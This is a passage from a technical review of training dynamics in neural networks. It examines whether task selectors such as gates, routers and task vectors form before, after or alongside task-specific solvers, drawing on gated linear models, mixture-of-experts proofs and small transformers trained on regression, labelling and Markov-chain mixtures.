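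In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied ReLU networks, which have no built-in gates and must learn their own gating. Each neuron acts as a gate because it outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network received an item and one of three contexts, both explicitly labelled, and had to output the item's properties. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. Jarvis and colleagues looked for a gated linear network that behaved exactly like the ReLU network throughout training, and found that only one gating pattern matched.

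In that pattern, a common pathway was active for every input and learned the average answer. Three other pathways learned what the average left out, and each was active in two of the three contexts. No neuron was specific to one context. A version with a separate pathway for each context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network. The task-specific solvers in this network were therefore combinations of shared pathways, and ablating one context's solver would also have damaged another's.

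The gates of the matching network stayed constant from the start of training, but this does not clearly show that selection formed before the solvers. The context was an explicit input, so selecting it required no inference, and the weights may have settled into the gating pattern too early to affect the loss. The evidence for an early common solver is clearer. In a version with two hidden layers, the common pathway formed around epoch 500 and the contextual pathways only around epoch 12,000, though the timing varied between runs.

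Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained the gates and weights together. Their model adds up several weight matrices, each multiplied by a gate:

y = Σ_p c^p W^p x

The model trained on one task at a time, in blocks, and never received task labels. The gates learned faster than the weights, and extra terms in the loss kept the gates positive and limited their total size.

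With two tasks and two weight matrices, the equations closely resemble those of the toy model. Let w̄ be how far the matrices have specialised in different tasks, c̄ the difference between the gates, and ε₁ and ε₂ the remaining errors on the parts of the output that belong to each task. If both matrices are equally specialised,

τ_c dc̄/dt = w̄(ε₁ − ε₂)

τ_w dw̄/dt = ½c̄(ε₁ − ε₂)

where τ_c and τ_w set how slowly gates and weights learn. Specialised weights speed up the gates, and separated gates speed up specialisation. Small initial weights slow the gates down, because the signal to a gate is proportional to the size of the weights it controls.

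The gates also protect what the weights have learned. When the task changes, a fast gate shuts off the matrix that doesn't suit the new task before the error can overwrite it. The paper's exact solution implies that midway through a switch, specialisation drops from 1 to about 0.97 if the gates learn ten times as fast as the weights, and to 0.71 if they learn at the same speed.

In simulations, the model reached a low loss in the first few blocks by fitting both matrices to the current task, while the gates mostly drifted. Later, each matrix kept to one task and the gates switched between them. The model could therefore solve a task before it could select one, but it overwrote that solution in the next block. The solvers that lasted formed alongside task selection. A control model with equal learning speeds and no constraints on the gates never developed this specialization.

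Several features of this model limit how far its result applies to transformers. Its gates are trained parameters that do not read the input, so gradient descent must readjust them from the model's errors whenever the task changes. A transformer infers the task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Transformer training data also usually mix tasks at random, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues found that longer blocks of one task led to more specialisation. They got a similar division of labour in an ordinary two-layer linear network, with specialisation in the first layer and gating in the second, but only after making the second layer learn faster and adding the same kind of constraints.

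### Routers and experts

A mixture of experts explicitly separates the selector, a router, from the solvers, which are subnetworks called experts. The router sends each input to one or a few experts. Some large language models use such layers, and theorists have asked how experts that start out nearly alike come to specialise and how the router learns where to send each input.

*Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest case of solvers forming first. Its data come in clusters, each with its own simple classification rule, and every input carries a signal that marks its cluster. A router sends each input to a single expert. The router's weights all start at zero, so random noise in its scores spreads the inputs evenly at first. Chen and colleagues proved that training then goes through an exploration stage, in which the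 router hardly changes while each expert becomes almost perfect on one cluster and stays poor on the others. The router learns to send each cluster to the experts that can handle it only after this stage.

This differs from the toy model, where the solvers cannot become different from each other without a selector. Here each expert's loss depends on its own answers, and it can lower that loss by learning one cluster's rule even if it receives inputs at random. Which rule it learns depends on its initial weights, which fit one cluster slightly better than the rest. The experts apply a cubic function, z³, so the gradient grows with the square of the existing fit and a small initial advantage quickly becomes large.

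Experiments showed how much depends on this amplification. With four clusters and eight experts, Chen and colleagues measured how thoroughly the router mixed the clusters, on a scale from 0 (each expert receives one cluster) to about 1.39 (an even mix):

| Experts | Test accuracy | Mixing of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93.0% | 1.30 |
| Cubic | 99.5% | 0.10 |

Linear experts could have represented the correct solution, but training didn't find it. In one run with cubic experts, four of the eight ended up with no data, and the other four each received one cluster.

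The training rule may also favour the experts. Chen and colleagues rescaled each expert's gradient to a fixed length, so the experts kept taking full-sized steps even while their outputs were tiny. They did not rescale the router's gradient, which is proportional to those outputs and so starts out very small. The rescaling stands in for Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, but Adam usually trains the router as well. The proof therefore shows that solvers can form before the selector under these conditions, but not that they would if both learned by the same rule.

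Later theoretical work mostly leaves this question open. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to nonlinear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. In its proof, the experts first specialise weakly, then the router learns to separate the clusters, and then the experts learn their tasks fully. But the training algorithm imposes this order, because it updates only the experts or only the router in each phase and resets the experts' weights after the router has learned. The proof does support the argument about gates, since the router learns in a single step from differences that already exist between the experts.

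*Guided by the Experts* (2025) trains the experts and router together instead of in phases, using a soft router that blends the experts' outputs rather than choosing one. It proves that the model recovers the features of a reference network one after another, but this order among features does not settle whether the router or the experts came first.

Some evidence also comes from practical training. *Grouter* (2026) replaced the router's choices with random ones at different points in training. Early on, this did not make training collapse, which the paper attributes to the experts' low specialisation. As the experts specialised, routing errors sent them unsuitable tokens and caused gradient spikes. The experiment shows when the experts came to depend on the router, but not when the router became able to tell inputs apart, because even a perfect router would make little difference while the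 experts were interchangeable. *Grouter* also reports that separating routing from expert training makes training more efficient, which fits the toy model's prediction that a ready-made selector speeds up the solvers' learning.

### From routers to transformers

A transformer's selector may differ from these routers in ways that affect the order. The router in Chen and colleagues' model uses a cluster signal that is present in every input, while a transformer given bit strings must compare several examples to identify the operator. Their experts are also separate networks, so each can specialise without affecting the others. In an ordinary transformer, every prompt passes through the same layers, so a change that helps with AND can harm XOR. Solvers that share weights may therefore need some selection before they can specialise, as in the toy model. Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers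 do not resolve the question of order either, because their routers assign individual tokens to experts, and those assignments need not match the tasks.

The kind of mutual dependence in the toy model also occurs in a simplified transformer. Gibson and colleagues reduced a two-layer, attention-only transformer to eight parameters plus weights for relative position, and analysed how it forms an induction head. The two most important quantities were δ, how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β, how strongly the second layer uses that information to find matches. A rough calculation suggests that only their product lowers the loss at first, so training should stall while both are near zero. A more careful calculation showed that weak statistical regularities in the data push each of them upwards separately.

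Gibson and colleagues tested this by removing the regularity that acts directly on δ. β still grew in proportion to training time, but δ now grew with the square of time because it depended on β to start growing. Since β and δ are two halves of a generic solver, not a selector and a task-specific solver, the result doesn't show whether the selector or the task-specific solver forms first. It does show that the length of such a plateau can depend on the data as well as on the initial weights.

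Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, note that most earlier theoretical work trains one component at a time while freezing the others, which fixes the order of learning in advance. They analysed attention-only transformers with all components learning together and no explicit router. For a broad class of tasks that require finding patterns in the prompt, they proved that a few interpretable quantities can describe the whole course of training if the weights start in a particular low-dimensional set. They observed in experiments, but did not prove, that training from other starting points moves towards this set.

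Musat and colleagues found that when several circuits could solve the same task, the initial weights decided which one the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the initial weights that led to each. They did not study task selection, but if selectors and solvers compete in a similar way, the order in which they form could vary between random seeds, even with the same architecture and data.

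## Small transformers trained on mixtures of regression tasks

The toy model predicts that a generic solver forms first, and that the selector and the specialised solvers then grow together. One experiment on a real transformer comes close to testing this. In *Emergence of Abstractions*, an earlier version of their paper on task vectors, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on four regression tasks and compared its activations with its errors during training. Their results are the most direct evidence that selection and task-specific solving form alongside each other.

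### Four tasks that differ in which inputs matter

Each training sequence contained 20 examples. An example pairs sixteen random numbers, x₁ to x₁₆, with a result

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + ε

where ε is a small amount of noise. Only four of the weights w differ from zero. Han and colleagues divided the inputs into four groups of four with no overlap, picked one group at random for each sequence, and drew new random values for its four weights. The group that matters, or sparsity pattern, is the task identity. Because the weights change with every sequence, a solver for pattern 1 cannot be a stored answer. It has to be a procedure that estimates four weights from the examples and ignores the other twelve inputs.

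The network followed the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer. The main text gives its width (the dimension of the residual stream) as 128, but an appendix gives 256 and reports 9.5 million parameters, a count that fits the larger width. Han and colleagues trained it for 80,000 steps to reduce its squared error on every result in the sequence, and repeated the run with five random seeds.

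Knowing the pattern turns a problem with sixteen unknowns into one with four, so four noiseless examples are enough. A simple solver that ignores the patterns might choose the smallest weights that fit the examples so far, and its expected squared error after k examples would be 4(1 − k/16). The gap between the two is large, as this calculation for the noiseless case shows:

| Examples seen | Expected error, pattern known | Expected error, pattern ignored |
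|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A network that has to infer the pattern cannot quite match the middle column. Any group of four inputs can fit four examples perfectly with suitable weights, so the network needs a fifth example to rule out the wrong groups.

Some generic solvers do better than the right-hand column. LASSO is a form of regression that adds a penalty for the absolute size of the weights. In its weighted version, it minimises

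Σ_i (y_i − w · x_i)² + λ Σ_j v_j |w_j|

where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty and v_j how heavily it falls on input j. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. LASSO therefore benefits from the fact that few inputs matter, but it has no knowledge that they come in fixed groups. Transformers can come to behave this way. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), a transformer trained on an equal mixture of dense and sparse regression closely followed LASSO on the sparse prompts.

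### Three points in training

The four patterns are equally hard, but the network did not learn them at the same time. Its error on pattern 1 dropped abruptly at epoch 10. Its error on the other three fell in two smaller steps, at epochs 10 and 40. Han and colleagues plotted the activations of layer 5 at three points along these error curves. They used UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing high-dimensional data to two dimensions.

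| Point | Activations in layer 5 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Patterns not separated | Resembles weighted LASSO on all 16 inputs |
| (b) | Pattern 1 apart, patterns 2 to 4 together | Begins to use 4-input regression for pattern 1 |
| (c) | All four patterns apart | Reaches the best 4-input regression for every pattern |

The small improvement on patterns 2 to 4 at epoch 10 may be a by-product of learning to recognise pattern 1. Once the network can rule out pattern 1 for a prompt, only twelve inputs can matter. For the simple solver above, that would reduce the error after eight examples from 2 to about 1.3. This is an inference from the design, but it suggests that selection can help even before each task has its own solver.

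Nothing in the data favours pattern 1, so its lead presumably comes from chance differences in the initial weights or the order of the data. An appendix reports three repeat runs. In two of them, the error on one pattern again followed a different course from the error on the other three, but in the third it fell together on all four, so the task mixture alone does not determine the stages.

### Swapping patterns at layer 5

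Han and colleagues tested whether later layers use these clusters by averaging the layer-5 activations over prompts with one pattern and patching the average into prompts with another. They did this at epoch 20, which corresponds to point (b), and again at convergence.

At epoch 20, only swaps between the two clusters raised the loss, and they raised it sharply. These were swaps in which prompts with pattern 1 received the average of pattern 2, 3 or 4, or the other way round. Swaps among patterns 2, 3 and 4 had no effect or lowered the loss slightly, as did patching a pattern's own average into its prompts. At convergence, every swap to a different pattern raised the loss considerably, and a pattern's own average lowered it more than at epoch 20, probably because an average over many prompts indicates the pattern more clearly than a single prompt does.

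Han and colleagues concluded that the network had two solvers at epoch 20, one for pattern 1 and one for the rest, and four by the end of training. The swaps that raised the loss are good evidence that later layers depended on the difference between the clusters. Patching in a pattern's own average did not raise it, so the increase was not just a side effect of patching. A stricter test would check whether the patched network's predictions match a regression on the four inputs of the substituted pattern.

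The harmless swaps are weaker evidence of how many solvers existed. At epoch 20 the activations for patterns 2, 3 and 4 lay in one cluster, so their averages were probably almost the same, and swapping them would have barely changed the input to the later layers. The swaps could therefore have been harmless even if those layers already contained a separate solver for each pattern and only lacked a signal to choose between them. The loss curves show that the network was not using such solvers effectively, but they do not rule out that it had begun to form them.

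### More patterns and overlapping patterns

Han and colleagues found the same coupling when they increased the number of patterns, but the result changed when patterns overlapped. In one variant, they used eight patterns in two groups of four that overlapped only within each group. The error followed the same curve for all eight patterns and fell steeply around epoch 5. The activations of the two groups separated at about the same time, but those for patterns within a group remained mixed even at convergence.

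In this variant the network learned to select a group rather than a single task. Han and colleagues suggested that it had developed shared procedures for the overlapping inputs. Telling overlapping patterns apart brings less benefit. If two patterns share three of their four inputs, for example, a solver that covers both has to estimate five weights instead of four. A study that counts only complete separation as selection would never record a selector forming here, although the network clearly distinguishes between the groups.

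Theory gives a reason for overlapping parts to come first. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analysed regression tasks whose possible weights lie in different low-dimensional subspaces with some directions in common. Their model has a single layer of linear attention, which simplifies to

ŷ = v · xᵀQKᵀc, with c = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i

Here x is the query, c summarises the n examples, and v, Q and K are learned during training. They showed that the model first learns the directions the tasks share, then quickly learns those that belong to a single task. The learned matrices are the same for every prompt, so this model cannot switch between solvers. The result helps explain why a generic solver comes first, but does not predict when a selector forms.

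The analysis by Kwon and colleagues also requires some overlap, whereas the four patterns in Han and colleagues' main experiment have none. Those patterns do share the general procedure of estimating weights from examples, and there is evidence that learning such a common procedure can take up much of early training. In *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024), transformers trained on more regression tasks at once left the initial loss plateau sooner. In a language version, a model trained only on a word-selection task stayed on the plateau for over 180,000 iterations. Adding a related task cut this to 3,200.

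A transformer may sometimes handle several tasks with one shared algorithm. In additional experiments for the reviewers of their paper, Han and colleagues trained the small transformer on four families of regression: linear, sparse linear, quadratic and leaky ReLU, in which negative results shrink by a constant factor. The network learned all but the quadratic family, while task decodability (TD) in layer 6 barely changed during training. They interpreted this as a sign that the three learned families share an algorithm and need no separate task vectors. Leaky ReLU regression, for instance, reduces to linear regression once the results are rescaled according to their sign. Their comparison of pruned attention heads also supported the idea of a shared algorithm.

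An appendix to the paper reports that activations for each family in this mixture are clearly separable after training, which is hard to reconcile with the flat TD curve. If the curve is right, the network solved three tasks without a selector that TD could detect, though it may still have had one. A negative output means something different in linear and leaky ReLU prompts, so a network that handles both accurately has to distinguish them somehow. TD relies on nearest neighbours and could miss that distinction if the activations vary mostly with each prompt's inputs and weights.

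Detection of task vectors can also depend on the prompt's format. Yang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on linear regression, with weights drawn from six clusters. They could extract task vectors when each prompt began with a special token. They found no evidence of task encoding when they instead put a marker between each input and its result, as Hendel and colleagues had done with language models. They also reported that, as the number of examples in a prompt increases, task vectors are clearest just before the loss levels off.

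### How closely selection and solving coincided

The evidence in the main experiment that the two abilities form at the same time consists of loss curves, UMAP plots at a few checkpoints, and TD scores. Han and colleagues did not define a threshold for either ability or report onset times with uncertainty intervals. The UMAP plots add uncertainty because UMAP can exaggerate or hide gaps between groups of points, and the reader has to judge by eye when two clusters have separated.

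The main text and appendix imply different orders for pattern 1, whose error fell abruptly at epoch 10. The main text says that its activations separated at point (b), and the patching for that point took place at epoch 20, so the network's behaviour could have changed several epochs before the cluster appeared. The appendix says that TD captures the separation at point (a), when the main text still describes the network as behaving like LASSO. That would put the selector slightly ahead. For patterns 2 to 4, the error fell at epoch 40, but the TD scores for individual layers come from epochs 10, 20 and 100. The appendix also plots TD throughout training and reports that it rises as the error falls, but the two curves could be correlated even if one lagged slightly behind the other.

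In an online summary, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) say that the two abilities emerge concurrently, but also that the network develops the best algorithm for each task "only when" the tasks are fully separable. The second statement allows for such a lag because it makes separation a precondition for the final solvers. Both statements can be true if the solvers follow separation almost immediately, but the published checkpoints are too far apart to confirm this.

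If TD and the loss improve together, the selector probably did not exist long before the solvers, at least in a form TD can detect. The solvers could still have formed first, because a solver has its full effect on the loss only once the network can select it. In the toy model, this order is unlikely when everything starts small, because an unselected solver receives little training, but the experiment does not test whether it occurs.

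The generic solver formed first. The network behaved like LASSO on all sixteen inputs before it used any four-input regression, as the toy model suggests. Any claim of simultaneous formation can therefore cover only task selection and the specialised solvers. It must also be assessed separately for each task, because in the main run the network could recognise and solve pattern 1 well before it could tell the other three patterns apart.

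More frequent checkpoints around epochs 10 and 40 could settle much of this. For example, researchers could patch pattern 1's average from epoch 20 into the network at epoch 8. If the network's error on pattern 1 dropped immediately, it already had a solver for that pattern. If the error didn't drop, that might only mean that the earlier network represented patterns differently.

They could also separate the two abilities in the network's behaviour. By varying the query slightly and recording how the prediction changes, they can estimate the weights ŵ that the network is in effect applying to the sixteen inputs. The share of those weights that falls on the right pattern is

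Σ_{j in pattern} ŵ_j² / Σ_{all j} ŵ_j²

and shows how well the network ignores irrelevant inputs. The distance between ŵ_j and the true w_j on the four relevant inputs shows how well it solves the regression. A network could do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Both would need comparing with LASSO on prompts with few examples, since with enough examples a generic solver also finds the right inputs.

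Saha and Aminmansour (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a small transformer on puzzles from the Alchemy benchmark and divided each task into components they could score separately. The model learned the components in discrete stages, from coarse to fine. A single accuracy curve could have hidden this order. They did not compare a selector with solvers.

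### Tasks named by an instruction

A model has to infer the task from a regression prompt, but Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, studied prompts that begin with an instruction identifying the task. They created 50 tasks, each consisting of five pairs of input and output symbols. The instructions were strings of other symbols generated from regular expressions, which are formal patterns for text, and each task had 152 instructions on average. To make some instructions confusing, they changed one symbol in an existing instruction and used the result to identify a new task.

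The tasks shared a vocabulary of 25 symbols, so the same input occurred in many tasks with different outputs. Training covered every input-output pair but only some of the instructions. At test time, the model therefore had to interpret a new instruction and recall a pair from training. Solving a task was a matter of memory, and most of the difficulty was in selecting the right one.

Wu and Varshney trained a six-layer GPT-2-style model with 23 million parameters. Throughout training, they took the activations at the input symbol, grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm, and compared the groups with the true tasks. Agreement improved steadily in all layers above the word embeddings and tended to be better in higher layers. The model reached its best validation accuracy at epoch 51, around when clustering began to level off. Three random seeds gave consistent results, as did models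 with widths of 32 and 2,048.

Accuracy followed a different curve, staying near zero for the first few epochs and then rising abruptly, although the training loss had been falling all along. Wu and Varshney hypothesised that the model first learns to identify the task through clustering, which then enables it to learn the answers. This would mean that task selection forms first, but their measurements do not establish that order. They did not report when clustering began, and it continued to improve long after accuracy had started to rise. In the higher layers, clustering and accuracy had a correlation above 0.6 over training, which would also be expected if the two developed together.

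The falling loss is also inconclusive. The model learned to predict the next symbol in the sequence, so some of the early decline may have come from learning what instructions look like. Accuracy does not measure partial progress. A model that had learned all the pairs but could not identify the task would be right about one time in ten, because each input symbol occurs in roughly ten tasks. Accuracy near zero suggests that the model had not reached that stage. This experiment shows no sign of an early generic solver like the one in the regression mixture, probably because a single guess for all tasks helps so little.

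Wu and Varshney also built the selector in advance. They trained a smaller model to predict a task label from each instruction, without showing it any input-output pairs, and then trained it on the full tasks. It learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than a model first trained only on the text of the instructions, or one with no such preparation. Having a selector from the start evidently helps the model learn the answers, as the toy model predicts. But the model learned how to group the instructions from the labels, so this result does not show that a model without labels would learn to select first.

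## Small transformers that must recall learned tasks

Wu and Varshney's network had to recall its answers from memory, but an instruction identified the task. In two other experiments, small transformers had to infer the task from the prompt and then recall what they had stored about it. Here, a solver is a set of answers or probabilities stored in the weights, and selection means retrieving the right set. In both experiments, the networks made useful predictions before they showed any sign of selection, but it is harder to tell whether they had already stored task-specific solvers by then.

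### Three accuracy plateaus on a labelling task

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the label of a query item that followed four labelled examples. The items came from 64 classes, and each item was its class's vector plus a little noise. Each of three tasks assigned every class one of 32 labels at random. All the labels in a prompt followed one task, which the prompt did not name. The examples did not include the query item, so the network could not copy the answer. It had to store 192 label assignments, 64 for each task, and work out from the examples which task applied.

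An invented fragment of such a mixture looks like this:

| Class | Label in task A | Label in task B | Label in task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

If an example pairs an item of class 2 with label 3, the task is B, and a query from class 1 gets label 9.

The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that output the label. Its accuracy rose in jumps, with plateaus in between. Minegishi and colleagues counted a jump wherever accuracy increased by more than 2.5 percentage points within 100 steps. They also tracked three attention measures. Let p(i,j) be how strongly position i attends to position j. The four example items are at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, their labels at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the query at 9. The measures are then

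query to itself = p(9,9)

query to labels = p(9,2) + p(9,4) + p(9,6) + p(9,8)

labels to their items = ¼ [p(2,1) + p(4,3) + p(6,5) + p(8,7)]

Different measures were high at each plateau:

| Accuracy | High in layer 1 | High in layer 2 | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Query to itself | Query to itself | Query only |
| About 75% | Query to labels | Query to itself | Query and labels |
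| 100% | Labels to their items | Query to labels | Query and complete examples |

At the last plateau, layer 1 copies each item into the position of its label, so the query receives complete item-label pairs when it attends to the labels in layer 2.

The attention measures changed at the same steps as the accuracy. To check that the attention patterns account for the plateaus, Minegishi and colleagues trained networks that were each restricted from the start to one plateau's pattern. Each network's accuracy levelled off at that of its plateau, and the network with the final pattern rose to 100 per cent without stopping at an earlier plateau. The network can therefore learn to select and recall without first going through a stage in which it ignores the examples.

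### How labels alone can help

The middle plateau is odd, because a list of labels without their items seems to contain little information. Minegishi and colleagues explained it with a simplified case that has two tasks, K classes and K labels, each label belonging to one class per task. The query then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears among the examples, it already belongs to another class, so the other candidate must be right. With four examples this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore

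½ + 2/(K − 1)

which is 79 per cent for 8 classes, 63 per cent for 16 and 56 per cent for 32. Networks restricted to the middle plateau's attention pattern matched these values almost exactly.

The network can use this rule to choose between two answers without representing the task at all. But the rule cannot explain the 75 per cent in the main experiment, because with 64 classes it would add only about three percentage points, even with just two tasks. The main experiment also had fewer labels than classes, so a label could be common in one task and rare or absent in another. If each class received its label independently, a rough calculation suggests that four labels would pick out the right one of three tasks in about three quarters of prompts. On that reading, the network already selects tasks at the middle plateau, but from poor evidence.

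Accuracy on prompts with labels shuffled among the examples rose at about the same time as the network reached the middle plateau, which supports the idea that the network ignores the pairing at this stage. Testing selection only with correctly paired examples would not reveal that the selector is using only half of the available information.

### Stored answers at the first plateau

At the first plateau, the network uses only the query. If it always gave one task's label, it would be right in about 35 per cent of cases, because that label is correct whenever the task applies and occasionally by coincidence when another does. Its accuracy of 30 to 40 per cent shows that it has learned something about each class. This may suggest, but does not establish, that the solvers formed before the selector.

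However, three kinds of memory could produce this accuracy. The network may have stored only one task's labels, three candidate labels for each class without recording which belong to the same task, or three complete tables without being able to choose between them. In the fragment above, a network with unsorted candidates would have stored that class 1 can have label 5, 9 or 20 and class 2 can have label 3, 5 or 9, but not that label 9 for class 1 goes with label 3 for class 2. Only complete tables would count as a task-specific solver for each task.

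The loss can rule out one of these possibilities. A network that confidently gave one task's label would have a very high loss on the other two tasks, while one that spread its probability evenly over three candidates would have a loss of ln 3, about 1.10 nats. But unsorted candidates and complete tables produce the same even spread on every prompt, so neither accuracy nor loss can distinguish the two.

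Researchers could check this with a probe trained to read task A's label for the query from the activations. They would train it on prompts with 48 of the 64 classes and test it on the other 16. Because the assignments are random, the probe cannot deduce the missing labels from the class. It can succeed only if the network marks task A's labels in the same way for every class. If the candidates are unsorted, it should be right no more than about a third of the time. Even if the probe fails, the tables may exist in the weights but not affect the activations until something selects them.

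Researchers could test that possibility by averaging the activations for task A at the last plateau and patching them into the network at the first. If the network then gave task A's labels for all classes, and likewise for B and C, the solvers existed before the selector. As with other patches between checkpoints, a failure would be inconclusive. Minegishi and colleagues reported neither test, so the first plateau is good evidence that the network stores answers before it can select a task, but not that it stores task-specific solvers by then.

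The order also depends on the data. When the noise was as strong as the class vectors, which made classes hard to memorise, the network skipped both lower plateaus. It also reached perfect accuracy in a single rise when prompts contained 16 or more examples. With 32 classes it tended to skip the first plateau, and with 128 or 256 it skipped the second. When one task was much more common than the others, the network memorised that task first, then went straight to making full use of the examples for the remaining tasks. A solver for the common task therefore came before selection, much like the blind guess that happens to match OR in the bit-string mixture.

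With more than one attention head, the stages overlapped. In a two-head network, one head attended to the query throughout. The other showed a label-only pattern at around step 30,000 and later used complete examples. Accuracy rose smoothly, so someone looking only at the accuracy curve would have missed these changes and might have concluded that stored answers and selection developed as one ability, although different heads contributed to each.

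### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

The generic solver is right only about a third of the time at Minegishi and colleagues' first plateau, but a generic solver can become almost as good as recall in the mixture of Markov chains that Gibson and colleagues used. Their mixture has K chains over ten states, each with its own table of 100 transition probabilities drawn at random before training. Each chain is a task, and the network must store the chain's table to recall it.

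The setting comes from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, in which Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on mixtures of 4 to 2,048 chains. They found that four strategies could explain the networks' predictions. Two rely only on the current sequence, and the other two identify the chain and retrieve its stored probabilities. Within each pair, one strategy uses how often each state occurs, and the other uses how often each state follows another.

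A small invented example shows how much the strategies can differ. Suppose there are only two states, 1 and 2, and two stored chains. The restless chain switches state with probability 0.9 and the sticky chain with probability 0.1. Both spend half their time in each state. After the sequence 1 2 1 2 1, the strategies assign the following probabilities to state 2:

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of 2 |
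|---|---|---|
| Count single states | (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 0.43 |
| Count what followed the current state | (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) | 0.75 |
| Identify the chain from single states and recall it | ½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Identify the chain from pairs and recall it | ≈ 1 · 0.9 | 0.90 |

The numbers added to the counts prevent probabilities of zero or one when the sequence is short. The two counting strategies are generic solvers because they work the same way for every chain. The single states do not distinguish the two chains here, so the third strategy averages the two chains' predictions. The pairs make the restless chain several thousand times more likely than the sticky one.

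Both recall strategies use the formula

P(b | a, S) = Σ_k P(k | S) · T_k(b | a)

where S is the sequence so far, a the current state, b a possible next state, and T_k(b | a) the stored probability that chain k moves from a to b. This has the same form as the equation for the bit strings. P(k | S) is the selector's part and T_k the solver's. The recall strategies differ only in how they calculate the first factor. If all chains are equally common, then

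from single states: P(k | S) ∝ Π_i p_k(s_i)

from pairs: P(k | S) ∝ p_k(s₁) · Π_{i≥2} T_k(s_i | s_{i−1})

Here p_k(s) is how often chain k visits state s in the long run, Π is a product over positions, and ∝ means the values are rescaled to add up to one.

Pairs of states are much better evidence of which chain produced a sequence than single states are. Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss of each ideal strategy for 128 chains. Recall based on pairs came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while recall based on single states needed about 1,000. Counting what followed the current state took about 10,000 states to become comparable to recall based on pairs. The network trained on sequences of at most 256 states, so with 128 chains it could gain both from storing the chains and from using pairs to identify them.

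### When each strategy appears

Gibson and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, each containing one attention head and an MLP, for up to a million steps. At checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, they measured how far its predictions were from those of the four ideal strategies. They also measured how strongly the first layer attended to the previous state and whether the second layer worked as an induction head. Behaviour and attention pointed to the same sequence of phases:

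| Number of chains K | Order of strategies during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Count single states → recall from single states → recall from pairs |
| From about 94 to an estimated 7,000 | Count single states → count what followed the current state → recall from pairs |
| Above an estimated 7,000 | Count single states → count what followed the current state |

With few chains, the network recalled from single states only briefly and moved gradually to pairs. With more chains, it began to count what followed the current state when it formed an induction head, and its loss dropped abruptly. The upper limit, which concerns how many chains the network can store, is an extrapolation. The lower boundary depends partly on chance. With 94 chains, some of 64 random seeds produced an induction head early, while others had not produced one after 50,000 steps.

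In the middle range, the ability to handle new chains appears and then fades, which researchers call transient generalisation. In Park and colleagues' experiment with 128 chains, the induction head appeared after about 600 steps, and the error fell on both training chains and new ones. Later the error rose again on new chains only. Instead of working out transitions from the sequence, the network was now retrieving stored chains, which helps only if the sequence comes from one of them. A test of task selection that used new tasks would therefore show it appearing and then fading, even though the network was getting better at selecting among the tasks it had learned.

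A generic solver therefore came first in every range, but which one depended on the number of chains. With few chains, recall replaced a crude solver that counted single states. With more chains, it replaced an induction head that could estimate any chain's transitions from a long enough sequence. Recall then offered a smaller improvement, and the network had more chains to store. Both differences could delay recall, so the time between the generic solver and recall is weak evidence of how hard selection itself is to learn.

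### The recall circuit

Gibson and colleagues traced which connections the network uses when it identifies chains from pairs. The computation has four steps:

1. The first attention head attends to the previous state, so each position now contains a pair of neighbouring states.
2. The first MLP turns each pair into a vector.
3. The second attention head averages these vectors over the sequence. The average is the task vector.
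4. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state.

In symbols,

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

π̂_n = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

where λ is the vector for a pair, φ_n the task vector after n states, ψ the decoding step and π̂_n the prediction. The selector covers the first three steps and makes the fourth depend on the task. The stored transition probabilities are in the decoder.

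In the two-state example, λ could be −1 for a switch and +1 for a repeat, so its average would be about −0.8 for the restless chain and +0.8 for the sticky one. If the average is strongly negative and the current state is 1, the decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to state 2. The average identifies the chain, but predicting the next state also requires the current state.

The first MLP is necessary because attention can only add up vectors. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for the earlier state and one for the later state, the average would reflect only how often each state occurred, and the restless and sticky chains would look the same. Each pair needs its own vector, which requires a nonlinear step before averaging.

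The final attention pattern in Minegishi and colleagues' network resembles this circuit. Labels first attend to their items, forming pairs, and the query then pools the pairs for an MLP to decode. That network had no MLP between its attention layers, so any nonlinear step before the pooling would have to come from the attention weights. The resemblance suggests that both networks split the computation similarly, but Minegishi and colleagues did not test this by patching the pooled vector.

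To find the circuit, Gibson and colleagues ablated one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered most, then ablated all the others together. With 32 chains, the remaining circuit still predicted well. With 64 or 128 chains it did not, and they had to restore many more connections to recover performance. The four steps therefore only partly describe how models trained on the larger mixtures work.

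### What the task vector contains

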